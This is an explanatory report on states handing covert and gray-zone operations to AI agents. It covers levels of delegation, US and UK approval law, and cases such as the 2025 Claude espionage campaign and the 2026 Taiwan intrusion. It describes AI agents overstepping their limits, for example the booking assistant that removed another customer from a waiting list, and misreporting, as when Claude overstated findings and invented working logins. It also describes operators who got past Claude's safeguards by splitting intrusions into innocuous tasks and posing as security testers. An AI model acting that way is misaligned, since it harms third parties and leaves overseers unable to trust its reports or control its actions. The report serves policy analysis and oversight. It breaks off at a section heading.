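# Delegating covert and gray-zone state operations to AI agents

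## What are covert and gray-zone operations, and what would it mean to delegate one to an AI agent?

States run secret operations to steal information, disrupt computer systems and influence politics abroad. Until recently, teams of people did this work. Officers recruited sources, technicians broke into networks, and linguists and analysts interpreted what they collected. Since 2025, some states have begun to hand parts of this work to AI agents. An AI agent is a program, built on an AI model, that uses tools such as a browser or a command line to pursue a goal over many steps without a human directing each one.

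According to Just Security, an online journal of security law and policy, the research firm Irregular found that leading AI models solved almost none of a set of expert-level hacking challenges until mid-2025, but 60 percent of them by late that fall. *The International Security and Military Implications of Agentic AI* (Rickli and Knappe, 2026) recounts an espionage campaign, reported by the AI company Anthropic in November 2025, in which Chinese operators used agents against some 30 organizations. In August 2026, a writer in Just Security pointed out that the memo behind a new US program for private firms to run cyber operations on the government's behalf does not rule out long-running AI agents.

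### Covert, clandestine and gray-zone operations

A covert operation is planned to "conceal the identity of, or permit plausible denial by, the sponsor", according to the definition that US intelligence agencies share, set down in the National Intelligence Council's *Updated IC Gray Zone Lexicon* (2024). Its effects may be visible to everyone. In 1953, for example, the CIA orchestrated the overthrow of Iran's elected government on President Eisenhower's authority. The government's fall was public, but the US wanted to hide its own role.

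A clandestine operation hides the act itself. If it succeeds, nobody outside the organization running it learns that it took place. Most spying is clandestine. In the breach of the US Office of Personnel Management that came to light in 2015, Chinese intelligence spent months inside federal networks copying the security-clearance files of millions of employees and contractors, which it could do only while nobody noticed. In *Covert Action and Clandestine Activities of the Intelligence Community*, DeVine (2022) distinguishes the strategic concealment of covert action, which hides who is behind an effort to change something abroad, from the tactical concealment of clandestine activity, which hides the activity.

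"Gray zone" describes how far a state goes, whether or not it hides its actions. The National Intelligence Council places the gray zone above peaceful diplomacy and trade but below armed conflict. It counts coercive or subversive acts as gray-zone activity if they break international norms or exploit the absence of norms. A state operating in the gray zone tries to stay below the level that would normally provoke an armed response. China's militarization of artificial islands in the South China Sea is a standard example, and China did it openly. Writers have also applied the term to Iranian plots to assassinate US officials and to Russian election disinformation, and some even to nuclear weapons development. The council cites one scholar's complaint that a term that covers everything becomes meaningless.

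The three terms describe different aspects of an operation, so one operation can fit all of them. If an intelligence service secretly enters a foreign power company's network and stays there for a year, the operation is clandestine. If the service then uses that access to black out a district for an hour and attributes the attack to an invented activist group, the operation becomes covert. It is also a gray-zone operation, because an hour's blackout is unlikely to start a war. Under the council's definitions, espionage in cyberspace leaves the target's data intact and available, while a cyber attack disrupts, manipulates or destroys it, and an intruder can switch from one to the other in a moment.

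Operations also vary in how secret they are. When Congress ordered the lexicon, it described a spectrum of adversary operations from covert through detectible, unattributable and deniable to open. In a deniable operation, as defined in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, the adversary intends the United States to detect the operation and identify who did it, but denies it to limit the response, whether or not anyone believes the denial. US law has a narrower category for the government's own operations, covert action, which covers activities meant to influence conditions abroad without the government's role being apparent or acknowledged. It excludes intelligence collection and traditional military activities, so two operations with similar effects can fall under different rules.

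### What an AI agent is

The word "agent" means different things in espionage and computing. In *Espionage in Our AI Future* (Mulligan 2026), as among intelligence officers generally, an agent is a foreigner who passes secrets to a case officer. An AI agent is software, though computer scientists have not agreed on exactly what qualifies. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent 2026) presents the definitions of two leading developers. OpenAI's focuses on the outcome, that the system accomplishes tasks on the user's behalf, while Anthropic's focuses on control, that a language model directs its own process and use of tools. Anthropic's definition is more informative about delegation because it identifies what the user gives up, which is control over how the task gets done. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence and Cyberattacks* (Congressional Research Service 2026), a briefing for Congress that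 notes the US military's growing interest in such systems, uses an IBM definition centered on "limited supervision."

The most practical description comes from six government cyber security agencies, the US National Security Agency among them, in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). An agentic system, on their account, has an AI model (usually a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) together with external tools, sources of data, a memory and some arrangement for planning. The parts work in a loop:

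1. The model reads its goal and whatever it knows of the present situation, and drafts a plan.
2. It calls a tool, for instance to run a command or open a web page.
3. The result goes back to the model and into the memory.
4. The model revises the plan and picks the next step, and the loop repeats until the model judges the goal met or reaches a limit that someone has set.

Some systems can also create sub-agents and give each a piece of the task. The agencies write that agents differ from earlier uses of language models partly in their ability to accomplish "underspecified objectives". For example, a user can ask an agent to minimize a server's downtime and leave it to work out what that involves.

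Software that acts alone is much older than agents built on language models. Rickli and Knappe point to airline scheduling and algorithmic trading, where programs have long run with a high degree of autonomy, and to AlphaGo, the 2016 system that mastered the board game Go. Each of those programs worked in one narrow domain, while agents built on language models can pursue a goal across many settings, including ones for which no programmer prepared them. But Rickli and Knappe also cite a 2025 estimate that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agentic AI actually did, so a government contract for "AI agents" is weak evidence of how much autonomy the government is buying.

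Malware could also act unattended long before language models. An early example is Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment. Falliere, O Murchu and Chien (2011), in *W32.Stuxnet Dossier*, found that it reprogrammed the controllers of one specific industrial system, and the security analyst Langner identified that target as Iran's nuclear program. Its makers had fixed everything beforehand, including the date in June 2012 when it would stop spreading, so the worm could not choose a different task when copies reached computers in other countries.

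### Four levels of delegation

Engineers have graded the autonomy of machines for decades. The *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces this history from Sheridan and Verplank's ten-level scale for the remote control of undersea equipment through the car industry's levels for automated driving. The usual reference for AI agents is the five-level scale in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), which sorts agents by the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. An observer can only read the activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

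They mainly argue that autonomy is a design decision, separate from capability. A very capable agent has low autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, while a program that can only do arithmetic has high autonomy if it runs all day with nobody watching. So the person who sets up an agent for an operation decides how much freedom it has, however capable the model is.

For a state operation, it helps to divide the scale slightly differently, into four levels based on what a human has approved before the agent acts.

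| Level | What a human decides beforehand | Illustration |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Advice | Every action; the agent only recommends | An agent ranks possible sites for a secret meeting, and a case officer picks one. |
| 2. Step-by-step approval | Each step, before the agent takes it | An agent drafts messages to a possible source and sends each one only after an officer has approved it. |
| 3. Approved plan | The target, the permitted methods and the limits | Officers approve the copying of documents from one named ministry by listed methods, and the agent carries out the steps without asking again. |
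| 4. Mandate | The goal and the outer limits | Officers tell an agent to find out a rival's negotiating position, and it chooses whom to target, how and when. |

Mulligan, a former CIA case officer, gives an example of level 1. He suggests that the kind of software that helps a retailer decide where to open a store could help a case officer choose a meeting site and plan a route that would expose anyone following. But the opposing service can run the same software and predict its recommendation, so he wants officers to use the tools and still make the choice themselves, with some human idiosyncrasy.

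The boundaries between levels are blurry in practice. An officer who approves forty steps an hour is formally at level 2 but probably close to level 3. Feng and colleagues list this kind of rubber-stamping as an open problem for any design that depends on approvals. Level 3 depends heavily on how specific the plan is. "Documents on the trade talks, from this ministry, by these three methods" is a plan, but "useful material from the government" is closer to a mandate, even if it is labeled a plan.

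Who must approve an operation and who must be told about it are questions at all four levels. What agents have done so far in state hacking, influence campaigns and intelligence work mostly falls within the first three. Broad mandates become an issue between levels 3 and 4, when humans stop approving particular targets and methods. At levels 3 and 4, no officer sees a step before the agent takes it. This makes it most pressing there to ask whether existing rules on autonomy cover these operations, whether agents follow their orders, and whether they could cause an unintended escalation. Deniability changes most at level 4, because a government could say, perhaps truthfully, that nobody ordered the particular act. Oversight is needed at every level but is hardest at level 4, where there are the fewest human decisions to inspect.

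### Labor, means and judgment

The levels describe how closely humans supervise. They leave open what a state has handed over, and that can be any of three things.

One is the labor of searching, translating, writing code, drafting messages and sorting the results. A service can delegate nearly all of this and still make every decision itself. *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), a paper from SCSP, a US think tank on technology and national security, claims that agentic systems can now augment every phase of recruiting human sources. This is a claim about labor. The paper also argues that espionage needs empathy, intuition and trust, and that no algorithm can replicate them. An agent could assist in every phase of a recruitment without exceeding level 1.

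States have always delegated the choice of means to people. A president who authorizes a coup does not pick every intermediary, and governments also work through proxies, groups that act at least partly on their behalf. Rickli and Knappe compare AI agents with real estate agents, who act within the authority a client has granted and decide for themselves how to sell the house. They stress that the broad goals still come from humans. An agent at level 3 has some choice of means, limited to a list, and an agent at level 4 has almost complete choice.

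Someone also has to judge whether an act is worth its risk. That includes asking whether the documents are worth the chance that the other side finds the intruder, whether exposure would compromise a source or wreck a negotiation, and whether it matters that the same server also handles a hospital's appointments. Officials who intend to keep this judgment for themselves can still hand it over when they let an agent choose the means, because the choice of means often determines the risk. An agent that chooses a faster way into a network over a quieter one is also deciding how much risk of discovery to accept.

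A small civilian case shows how this happens. In August, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) drew attention to a news report about a person who had asked an AI assistant to book gym classes. The assistant altered the booking system to reserve classes further ahead than the gym allowed. It also removed another customer from a waiting list and then could not undo the removal. The user had not explicitly approved either step, and nobody had knowingly asked the assistant to decide whether a class was worth another customer's place in the queue, but it made that trade-off when it acted.

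If an agent can choose its means freely but must stop for approval before doing anything consequential, it still makes part of the judgment its superiors meant to keep, because it decides when to ask. Feng and colleagues warn that an agent may find it hard to determine reliably which actions are consequential. In a secret operation, a routine-looking login might belong to a system that an adversary would go to great lengths to protect.

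## Who must approve a covert operation, and who must be told?

In the United States, the approval and notification rules depend on how the law classifies the operation. For a covert action, the president must make a written determination called a finding, and the intelligence committees of Congress must normally receive it before the operation starts. The military can run an operation with much the same effect on the secretary of defense's authority, and different committees may hear of it only at their next quarterly briefing. Congress wrote the stricter rules for covert action after learning how presidents had conducted it without them.

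### Why presidents have to sign

For most of the Cold War, presidents approved covert action in ways that left little trace. Radsan (2009), a former CIA lawyer, calls this the age of plausible deniability in *An Overt Turn on Covert Action*. He writes that the CIA often carried out routine operations without asking the White House. On bigger ones, a president might hint at his approval and put nothing on paper, so that CIA officers would take the blame if the operation failed. Congress mostly went along. When the CIA offered to brief Senator John Stennis on one operation, he replied, "don't tell me. Just go ahead and do it".

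Deniability protected presidents from blame, but it weakened their control and left later investigators without a record. The CIA plotted to kill Fidel Castro and evidently believed it had the authority to. Neither President Kennedy nor his brother Robert, the attorney general, seems to have put anything about the plots in writing.

In 1974, after Vietnam, Watergate and revelations about the CIA's work in Chile and its spying on Americans, Congress passed the Hughes-Ryan amendment. It barred the CIA from spending money on foreign operations, other than intelligence gathering, unless the president found each one important to national security and reported it to Congress "in a timely fashion". A president who had made such a finding could no longer claim ignorance of the operation. In 1976 a Senate investigation led by Frank Church considered recommending a ban on all covert action, but decided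 to accept such action as an exceptional measure against grave threats.

Hughes-Ryan covered only the CIA, did not require a written finding, and could send the finding to as many as eight committees. A 1980 law cut the eight to two and extended the reporting duty to other agencies, but it still required only notice "in a timely fashion" when Congress had not been told beforehand. The Reagan administration relied on that phrase in the Iran-Contra affair. It sold missiles to Iran in the hope of freeing hostages in Lebanon, passed some of the profits to the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, and told the intelligence committees nothing for ten months. In December 1985 Reagan also signed a finding to cover an arms shipment the CIA had helped with a month earlier. His national security adviser, John Poindexter, later testified to tearing it up. In 1991 Congress wrote most of the rules that apply today.

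### What a finding must contain

Those rules are in section 3093 of Title 50, the U.S. Code's *Presidential approval and reporting of covert actions*. The president must determine that the action is necessary to support "identifiable foreign policy objectives" and is important to national security. The finding then has to meet five conditions:

1. It must be in writing. In an emergency, officials can start from a record made at the time of the decision, but they must turn it into a written finding within 48 hours.
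2. It cannot approve anything that has already happened, apart from that emergency allowance.
3. It must specify every government department, agency or entity that may fund the action or take a significant part in it.
4. It must state whether the government expects to use an outside party to fund the action, take a significant part in it or carry it out.
5. It cannot authorize a violation of the Constitution or of any US statute.

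The law's text requires a finding to specify whether the president contemplates using a third party, but not to name it. Radsan reads the law more strictly, as requiring the finding to identify outside parties as well as agencies. The text does not count contractors as third parties, so a finding need not mention a company working under a government contract. This exclusion matters more since the August 2026 memorandum on private firms in cyber operations.

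The fifth condition leaves out much of international law. *Requiem for a Heavyweight* (2024), a note in the Harvard Law Review, quotes two nominees for CIA general counsel, one chosen by President Trump and one by President Biden. Both told senators that the condition does not cover customary international law, or treaties that take effect in US law only once Congress implements them. So US law allows a finding to approve an operation that breaches another state's sovereignty.

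In section 3094, Congress also barred agencies from spending money on a covert action until the president has issued the finding. But neither section specifies how detailed a finding must be. Radsan observes that Congress seems to accept short and general ones. A 2018 finding reportedly let the CIA choose its own cyber operations against several countries.

### What Congress hears, and when

The president must report the finding in writing to the Senate and House intelligence committees as soon as possible after approving it, and before the action begins. Congress made clear in 1991 that it was not requiring the committees' approval, so their influence comes from objecting in private and from the power to withhold money. Presidents and legislators have fought hard over when the committees must be told because, as Radsan points out, Congress cannot cut off funds for an operation that is already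 over.

One exception to full advance notice lets the president, in "extraordinary circumstances affecting vital interests", limit the finding to eight people: the chair and senior minority member of each intelligence committee, the speaker and minority leader of the House, and the majority and minority leaders of the Senate. The president can add other congressional leaders. The eight must receive written reasons for the restriction, and within 180 days the president must either open the finding to all members of the two committees or give reasons again. Since 2010 the committees' other members have also had a right to know that a restricted finding exists and to get a general description of it.

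Critics doubt that eight people can adequately oversee covert operations. Suzanne Spaulding, another former CIA lawyer whom Radsan cites, argued that leaders working alone cannot be expected to work through the legal questions and investigate the facts.

The president can also give no advance notice, provided he later informs the committees "in a timely fashion" and explains the delay. Congress had wanted a 48-hour limit, but President George H. W. Bush vetoed an earlier bill and lobbied against the limit. He wrote that he expected to give notice within a few days in such cases and would rely on his constitutional powers to justify any longer delay. The law therefore still contains the phrase "in a timely fashion," which the Reagan administration had stretched to cover a delay of ten months.

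Reporting continues after the operation starts. Agency heads must keep the committees "fully and currently informed", including about significant failures. The president must also notify them in writing of any significant change to an approved action, and of any significant new undertaking under an existing finding. To judge whether an undertaking is significant, the president has to consider, among other things, whether it:

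- carries a significant risk of loss of life;
- needs wider legal authority or a lot of money;
- risks exposing intelligence sources or methods;
- could foreseeably do serious damage to diplomatic relations if it came to light.

Officials make such changes in a memorandum of notification, which can keep a finding in use for a long time. According to reporting that Radsan cites, the order that sent the CIA after al Qaeda in September 2001 was a ten-page memorandum amending a counterterrorism finding that Reagan signed in 1986.

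Section 3093 bans any covert action "intended to influence United States political processes, public opinion, policies, or media." Because that wording depends on intent, a false story that an agency plants abroad for foreign readers does not break the ban merely because Americans come across it.

### Why the legal label matters

All of this applies only if the operation is a covert action, meant to influence political, economic or military conditions abroad with the US role hidden. Section 3093 excludes several kinds of work:

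- activities whose primary purpose is to acquire intelligence, along with traditional counterintelligence and security work;
- traditional diplomatic or military activities, and routine support for them;
- traditional law enforcement by US law enforcement agencies, and routine support for it;
- routine support for other agencies' open activities abroad.

Spying therefore needs no finding, although agencies must still tell the intelligence committees about significant operations they are planning. In a computer network, the difference between spying and covert action can be small. An AI agent that copies files from a foreign ministry is collecting intelligence. If it alters one of those files to sway a negotiation, the same intrusion probably becomes a covert action, which the president should have approved first.

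The most contested exclusion is for traditional military activities, which the 1991 act did not define. In a report accompanying the act, which DeVine quotes, Congress explained that it meant activities by military personnel under the direction and control of a US military commander, connected with hostilities that were under way or for which the leadership had approved planning. The US role in the overall operation had to be apparent or acknowledged, even if a particular step stayed secret. *Requiem for a Heavyweight* identifies four considerations in the legislative record, none of them decisive alone. Three match that description, and the fourth is whether people have customarily regarded the activity as military.

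Who carries out an operation does not determine whether it is a covert action. Navy special forces raided Osama bin Laden's compound in 2011 under a military chain of command, but a former deputy director of the CIA has described the raid as a covert action.

Whether an operation is labeled a covert action or a military operation affects which committees are told about it and when. The intelligence committees generally get advance notice of each covert action. DeVine writes that the armed services committees generally hear about secret military operations after they have begun, often as part of a briefing on a larger campaign. An official who wants less scrutiny therefore has a reason to prefer the military label.

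The House intelligence committee complained in 2009 that the Pentagon labeled secret intelligence gathering "operational preparation of the environment", a kind of traditional military activity, wherever it saw "the slightest nexus of a theoretical, distant military operation". As a result, the intelligence committees often never saw the operations, and the House committee doubted that the defense committees would examine work outside their jurisdiction. It repeated the complaint in 2016. The committee was defending its own authority, but it was also describing operations it had learned about late or by accident, if at all.

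The president also has some control over what counts as a covert action. Courtney Elwood, a CIA nominee, told the Senate in 2017 that it is up to the president to define the scope of a covert action and decide whether to acknowledge the US role. Courts are unlikely to interfere. *Requiem for a Heavyweight* argues that a constitutional challenge to the breadth of the covert action statute is plausible in theory but would almost certainly fail, because judges defer to presidents on intelligence.

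### The military route

Cyber operations did not fit the 1991 description well. A military unit that secretly disrupts a server in a country at peace with the United States is not taking part in hostilities, and nobody plans to acknowledge its role. Officials argued for years over whether such an operation needed a finding. According to the 2018 conference report that DeVine quotes, this uncertainty had in practice limited what the Pentagon could propose outside war zones to operations it could conduct openly from infrastructure traceable to the United States.

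Congress ended the argument that year by amending section 394 of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*. A clandestine military cyber operation now counts as a traditional military activity. The president or the secretary of defense must authorize it, and it must serve one of three broad purposes: carrying out a military plan or an order from either official, defending against attacks or malicious cyber activity, or supporting information-related capabilities. Every quarter, the secretary briefs the armed services and appropriations committees of both houses on the previous quarter's operations.

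The word "clandestine" is misleading here because it normally describes an operation that nobody is meant to notice. Section 394 applies it to operations that the government intends will "not be apparent or acknowledged publicly". Section 3093 uses almost the same words to describe the hidden US role in a covert action. Chesney (2019), in *Covert Military Information Operations and the New NDAA*, calls "clandestine" the wrong word because the category includes deniable operations whose effects anyone can see. The CIA would need a finding to cause a blackout in secret, but US Cyber Command, the military's cyber force, would not.

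Section 395 of the U.S. Code's Title 10 adds a faster report for the riskier cases. The secretary must give the defense committees written notice within 48 hours *after* a "sensitive" military cyber operation. To qualify, the armed forces must have intended a cyber effect on a terrorist organization or a country with which they are not in acknowledged hostilities. At least one risk must also rate medium or high:

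- unintended damage to others;
- a gain or loss of intelligence;
- political retaliation;
- detection, where the operation was meant to stay hidden.

The secretary can add other cases. Most of these ratings are forecasts, and the retaliation rating comes from an assessment in the operation's own planning document. So whether Congress gets prompt notice depends partly on the accuracy of the planners' predictions, although damage that turns out to be medium or high also triggers notice.

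Oversight is weaker for preparatory operations. Ali (2019), in *The Bloody Nose*, argued that section 395 would not change oversight of cyber operations that prepare for a conventional attack. Congress has since rewritten the section's definition of covered operations, but it still includes only those intended to achieve a cyber effect. An intrusion that only secures access for later use arguably falls outside it.

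Section 396 of the U.S. Code requires the secretary to send the defense committees the combined results of legal reviews of cyber capabilities intended for use as weapons every quarter. If the military uses an approved capability, the secretary must report it within 48 hours. Sections 395 and 396 both exempt covert actions, which are reported to the intelligence committees instead.

Congress then classed clandestine military operations "in the information environment", including propaganda, as traditional military activities, as it had already done for hacking. It did so in section 1631 of the 2020 defense authorization act, which appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Principal Information Operations Advisor*. The section affirms that the military can conduct these operations outside hostilities to defend the United States, its allies or its "interests", a purpose that Chesney considers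 very broad. He doubts that they would easily have qualified as traditional military activities without the section, since many are unconnected to any expected fighting. The secretary must cover all of them in quarterly briefings, but section 1631 has no 48-hour rule for sensitive cases, which Chesney thought was probably a mistake.

Congress partly corrected this in December 2022 with section 398 of the U.S. Code. The military must now notify the defense committees in writing within 48 hours after it starts a new plan to persuade foreign audiences or changes the scope of an existing one. The notice must cover the plan's objectives, intended audience, tactics, personnel, cost and expected duration. This is more detail than section 3093 requires in a finding, but the notice describes the plan and not each message sent under it. Section 398 also bars the military from spending money on clandestine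 persuasion designed to influence US politics, opinion, policies or media.

| Operation | Who must authorize it | Who in Congress hears | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert action | The president, in a written finding | Intelligence committees, or eight leaders in extraordinary circumstances | Normally before it starts |
| Intelligence collection | No finding needed | Intelligence committees | In advance, if it is significant |
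| Clandestine military cyber operation | The president or the secretary of defense | Defense committees | At a quarterly briefing, plus within 48 hours afterwards if it is sensitive |
| Clandestine military information operation | The president or the secretary of defense | Defense committees | At a quarterly briefing, plus within 48 hours of starting a new persuasion plan or changing one |

Chesney judges the cyber rules favorably overall. Congress freed the military to compete below the level of war and created a parallel reporting system to replace the one it had set aside. But the new system mostly informs Congress afterwards, so legislators can use it to change a continuing operation or stop the next one, but seldom to stop an operation before it begins.

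### The British system

In the United Kingdom, a minister makes the decision, and the law does not separate covert action from spying. Under section 7 of the Intelligence Services Act 1994, the secretary of state, in practice usually the foreign secretary, can authorize acts abroad by MI6 or the signals intelligence agency GCHQ for which the people carrying them out would otherwise be liable under British law. The minister must be satisfied that the acts are necessary for the agency's functions and that arrangements exist to keep their nature and likely consequences reasonable. An authorization lasts up to six months and is renewable. It can cover one act, a described class of acts or a whole operation, so a British minister, like a US president, can give specific or broad approval.

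Only some operations need a judge's approval. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, an intelligence agency generally needs a warrant to hack a device for data if there is a connection with the British Islands. Except in urgent cases, a judicial commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must approve the minister's decision before the warrant takes effect. A section 7 authorization needs no such approval, though the Investigatory Powers Commissioner reviews its use afterwards. Parliament receives no equivalent of a finding, but its Intelligence and Security Committee can examine operations, mainly ones that have ended.

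### The people between approval and act

Neither country's rules require a president or minister to approve every step. A finding can be a few pages written in general terms, and a section 7 authorization can cover a whole class of acts. Lawmakers could accept this because they assumed that identifiable officers, who answered to superiors and could lose their careers, would make the remaining decisions. The wording of the rules reflects this assumption. Under section 3093, any "employee, contractor, or contract agent" of an agency taking part in a covert action is subject to written rules. The 1991 description of traditional military activities begins with "activities by military personnel" under a commander. A British minister can limit an authorization to particular people.

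An AI agent is none of these. In law it is equipment, which section 3093 does not require a finding to list. A president could therefore approve an operation and report it properly without disclosing in the finding that software would choose the targets. Agencies must give the intelligence committees information on request, so members could find out if they thought to ask. Section 398 comes closer to requiring disclosure for military persuasion campaigns, because a full account of tactics would presumably mention the agent.

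The duty to report significant changes depends even more on people. Before the president can tell Congress that an operation has gone beyond its finding, someone has to notice that the next step carries a new risk to life or to relations with another country. An officer about to take that step can recognize the change and ask a superior. If an AI agent takes the step on its own, the first person able to recognize the change may be whoever reads the log afterwards.

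## What have AI agents done in state hacking so far?

In 2025, AI agents did most of the hands-on hacking in the best-documented campaign that investigators have attributed to a state. People chose the targets and approved the main steps. In July 2026, agents that apparently had less supervision broke into Taiwanese government systems, but nobody has publicly shown who directed them. The US Army wants to build agents for its own cyberattacks. Most evidence about actual intrusions comes from logs and working files that outsiders managed to read.

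### The 2025 campaign run with Claude

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage operation that used Claude Code, its AI agent for programmers. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted about 30 organizations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins. It spent ten days mapping the operation, banning accounts as it found them and alerting the authorities and some of the affected organizations.

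The operators had built a program around Claude that split each intrusion into small technical jobs and gave them to several copies of the model at once. Each job looked legitimate on its own, and the operators posed as security professionals testing their clients' defenses. The group mostly used freely available security-testing tools instead of writing its own malware, and put its engineering effort into connecting those tools to Claude.

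Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People mainly stepped in between phases, whereas in hacking cases the company had reported only a few months earlier, they were still directing the model throughout.

| Phase | What Claude did | What people decided |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Whom to attack |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the networks of several targets in parallel | Almost nothing once it had begun |
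| Breaking in | Found weaknesses, prepared a way in and wrote up its findings | Whether to go from looking to breaking in |
| Spreading through the network | Collected logins and worked out what each one opened | Whether to use the stolen logins, and whether to enter especially sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases and sorted the contents by intelligence value | What to take and keep |
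| Keeping records | Documented the operation throughout | Apparently, which other teams would take over the access |

People approved Claude's work quickly. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude works for 1 to 4 hours and a person for 2 to 10 minutes. In its example of a database theft, Claude works for 2 to 6 hours, then a person spends 5 to 20 minutes reviewing the findings and approving what to take. By then, Claude has already created a lasting way back into the system and downloaded the results. Both steps make the victim more likely to notice something, so much of the risk comes before the person's approval.

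This campaign falls between two of the four levels of delegation, step-by-step approval and an approved plan. People named each target and approved each new phase, but did not see most of the steps within a phase before Claude took them.

Claude also often overstated what it had found and sometimes made things up. For example, it listed logins that did not work and presented publicly available information as a critical discovery. The operators had to check everything, which Anthropic considered an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. These errors could also mislead the operators, who relied on Claude's description of a network when deciding whether to go deeper into it.

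Outside experts questioned how autonomous the campaign was. Their comments in Live Science's *Experts divided over claim that Chinese hackers launched world-first AI-powered cyber attack* suggested that humans led the operation and used the model as a tireless assistant. Some added that even this would make espionage easier for more people, because the tools are available off the shelf.

Part of this disagreement is about the word "autonomous", since Anthropic agrees that people picked the targets and approved the critical steps. The rest is about Claude's share of the work, which Anthropic put at 80 to 90 percent based on the pace, volume and pattern of requests to Claude. At the peak, Claude was handling several operations per second, too many for a person to have directed each one, which is good evidence that software was running the attacks from moment to moment. But Anthropic could see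 only what passed through Claude. If the operators also hacked by hand with other tools, or spent days following up Claude's false leads, they did more than 10 to 20 percent of the work.

Outsiders cannot easily check the rest of the account either. Anthropic names no victims in its report and does not give its evidence for linking the group to China. It also has a commercial interest in its conclusion that defenders should use more AI.

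### The intrusion in Taiwan

On August 12, 2026, the Israeli security company Dream published an analysis of an AI-run attack on an unnamed government in Asia, and the Financial Times identified the victims as Taiwanese. The next day, Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs announced that hackers had used AI agents against government agencies in July. Many news reports merged the two accounts, but the government confirmed much less than Dream described.

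In *Taiwan says it was targeted last month in AI-driven hacking campaign* (Blanchard and Satter, 2026), the ministry said that its monitoring units detected an "abnormal attack" in July, that a national security institute began issuing alerts on July 20, and that the affected agencies have since dealt with the incident. It said the attackers operated from overseas and combined manual hacking with AI agents such as OpenClaw, an open-source program. The ministry did not name a country (Focus Taiwan, *AI agents used in cyberattacks on Taiwan government websites*, 2026). It said the agents made the attacks faster, cheaper and larger (Liu, *Hackers used autonomous AI agents to attack Taiwan*). Its reported statements do not include a count of stolen accounts or records.

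Those numbers come from the company Dream, which found an online archive of nearly 1,400 of the attackers' working files. *Autonomous AI agents hit Asian government in four-day breach* (Lagonsin, 2026) summarizes its findings. Over about four days, up to eight agents at a time launched 12 waves of attacks, took over 85 government accounts and copied more than 2,500 personnel records. When one approach failed, the agents searched public security research for others, scored the options by chance of success and shifted their effort to the most promising.

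Separate agents also rechecked findings before the system treated them as confirmed. This was a response to the kind of false report that had slowed the Claude campaign. Dream's figures do not show how reliable the checking was, but the operators had moved at least some of it from people to software.

Dream called the attack "near-autonomous." The company explains in CyberScoop's *Researchers observe first ‘near-autonomous’ AI attack on government target in Taiwan* that the attackers designed the system to adapt during the operation without human intervention, but that building it took careful, skilled work. Cris Thomas, a security researcher at Semgrep, told Blanchard and Satter that somebody had to choose whom to attack and set an objective. Kevin Surace, who runs the security company TokenCore, similarly said in SC Media's *Taiwan confirms AI-assisted cyberattack on government systems*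 that the agents had considerable freedom, but within a mission that people had defined.

It is unclear whether that freedom included choosing targets. According to Dream, the attack spread from its primary targets to government technology suppliers, a government email system, a nuclear safety agency and at least seven energy companies. An operator may have supplied those names, or the agents may have picked them while pursuing a broader goal, in which case software decided to probe a nuclear regulator. In the passages that CyberScoop quotes, Dream attributes the expansion to "the attacker", which could mean the operator or the agents. The same passages describe the agents scanning these organizations for weaknesses, although some news reports suggest that the agents broke into them.

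Dream did not attribute the attack to a state or a known group, but it found that the operators' own notes were in Simplified Chinese, the script of mainland China. In TechRadar's *World-first autonomous ‘end-to-end’ AI attack against Taiwan tied to Chinese hackers*, Collin Hogue-Spears of the software security company Black Duck accepts that this evidence points to an operator from the mainland and that the targets match what Beijing would want to collect. But Hogue-Spears sees no proof that the Chinese government directed the attack. The article's opening summary nevertheless blames China.

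Hogue-Spears also found gaps in Dream's analysis. Dream did not identify the AI model or publish technical markers that other defenders could search for. It says in its summary that the attackers installed backdoors, but in its detailed account the system blocked the attempt. Dream also declined to share its data with Reuters. So the ministry's statement is good evidence that agents took part in an attack on Taiwan, but the estimate of how much was stolen depends on one company's reading of files that others have not been able to examine.

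The attack was not technically advanced. Hogue-Spears notes that the agents entered through familiar kinds of weakness, and that their search for unknown flaws found nothing that worked on the live systems. Automated scanners have tested thousands of possible entry points at high speed for twenty years. The agents' ability to connect the steps was new. They used what they gained in one system to try another, and returned to a suspected weakness until they could exploit it.

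This matters to states because skilled hackers are scarce. Harry Thomas, co-founder of the security company Frenos, told SC Media that the number of skilled operators used to limit how many sophisticated attacks an adversary could mount, and that agents are beginning to remove this limit. Trey Ford of the security company Bugcrowd pointed out that an agent can map 21 government systems in four days and still not know which of them matter. An intelligence service would therefore still want people who know what it is looking for.

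The Taiwan attackers also depended less on any one company, because they built their system from public AI models and open-source agent software. Anthropic shut the 2025 group out of Claude by banning its accounts. If the Taiwan attackers ran an open model on their own computers, no company could have cut them off that way.

### Attacks with no established sponsor

Agents have also helped hackers break into other governments. The security company Trend Micro tracked a group that compromised six Mexican government bodies between December 27, 2025, and January 4, 2026. An AI agent helped the group enter the networks and spread within them, and in some cases the group stole the data it was after. Nobody has established that a state sponsored the attack, and the choice of victims does not settle the question because criminals steal government data too.

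In July 2026, the security company Hunt.io found an attacker's files exposed on a server in Hong Kong. Its analysis, *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended*, describes an agent exploring the ministry's network on its own while the operation was still under way. Hunt.io treats the case as espionage. Hermes was also in the Taiwan files from the same month, but anyone can download it, so this does not show that the same people were responsible.

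Several reports called the Taiwan intrusion the first autonomous AI attack on a government. Whether it was depends on how much human involvement an attack can have and still count as autonomous. Anthropic had already reported in 2025 that Claude got into government agencies, and the attack on Mexico began about seven months before the one on Taiwan.

### What the US Army is building

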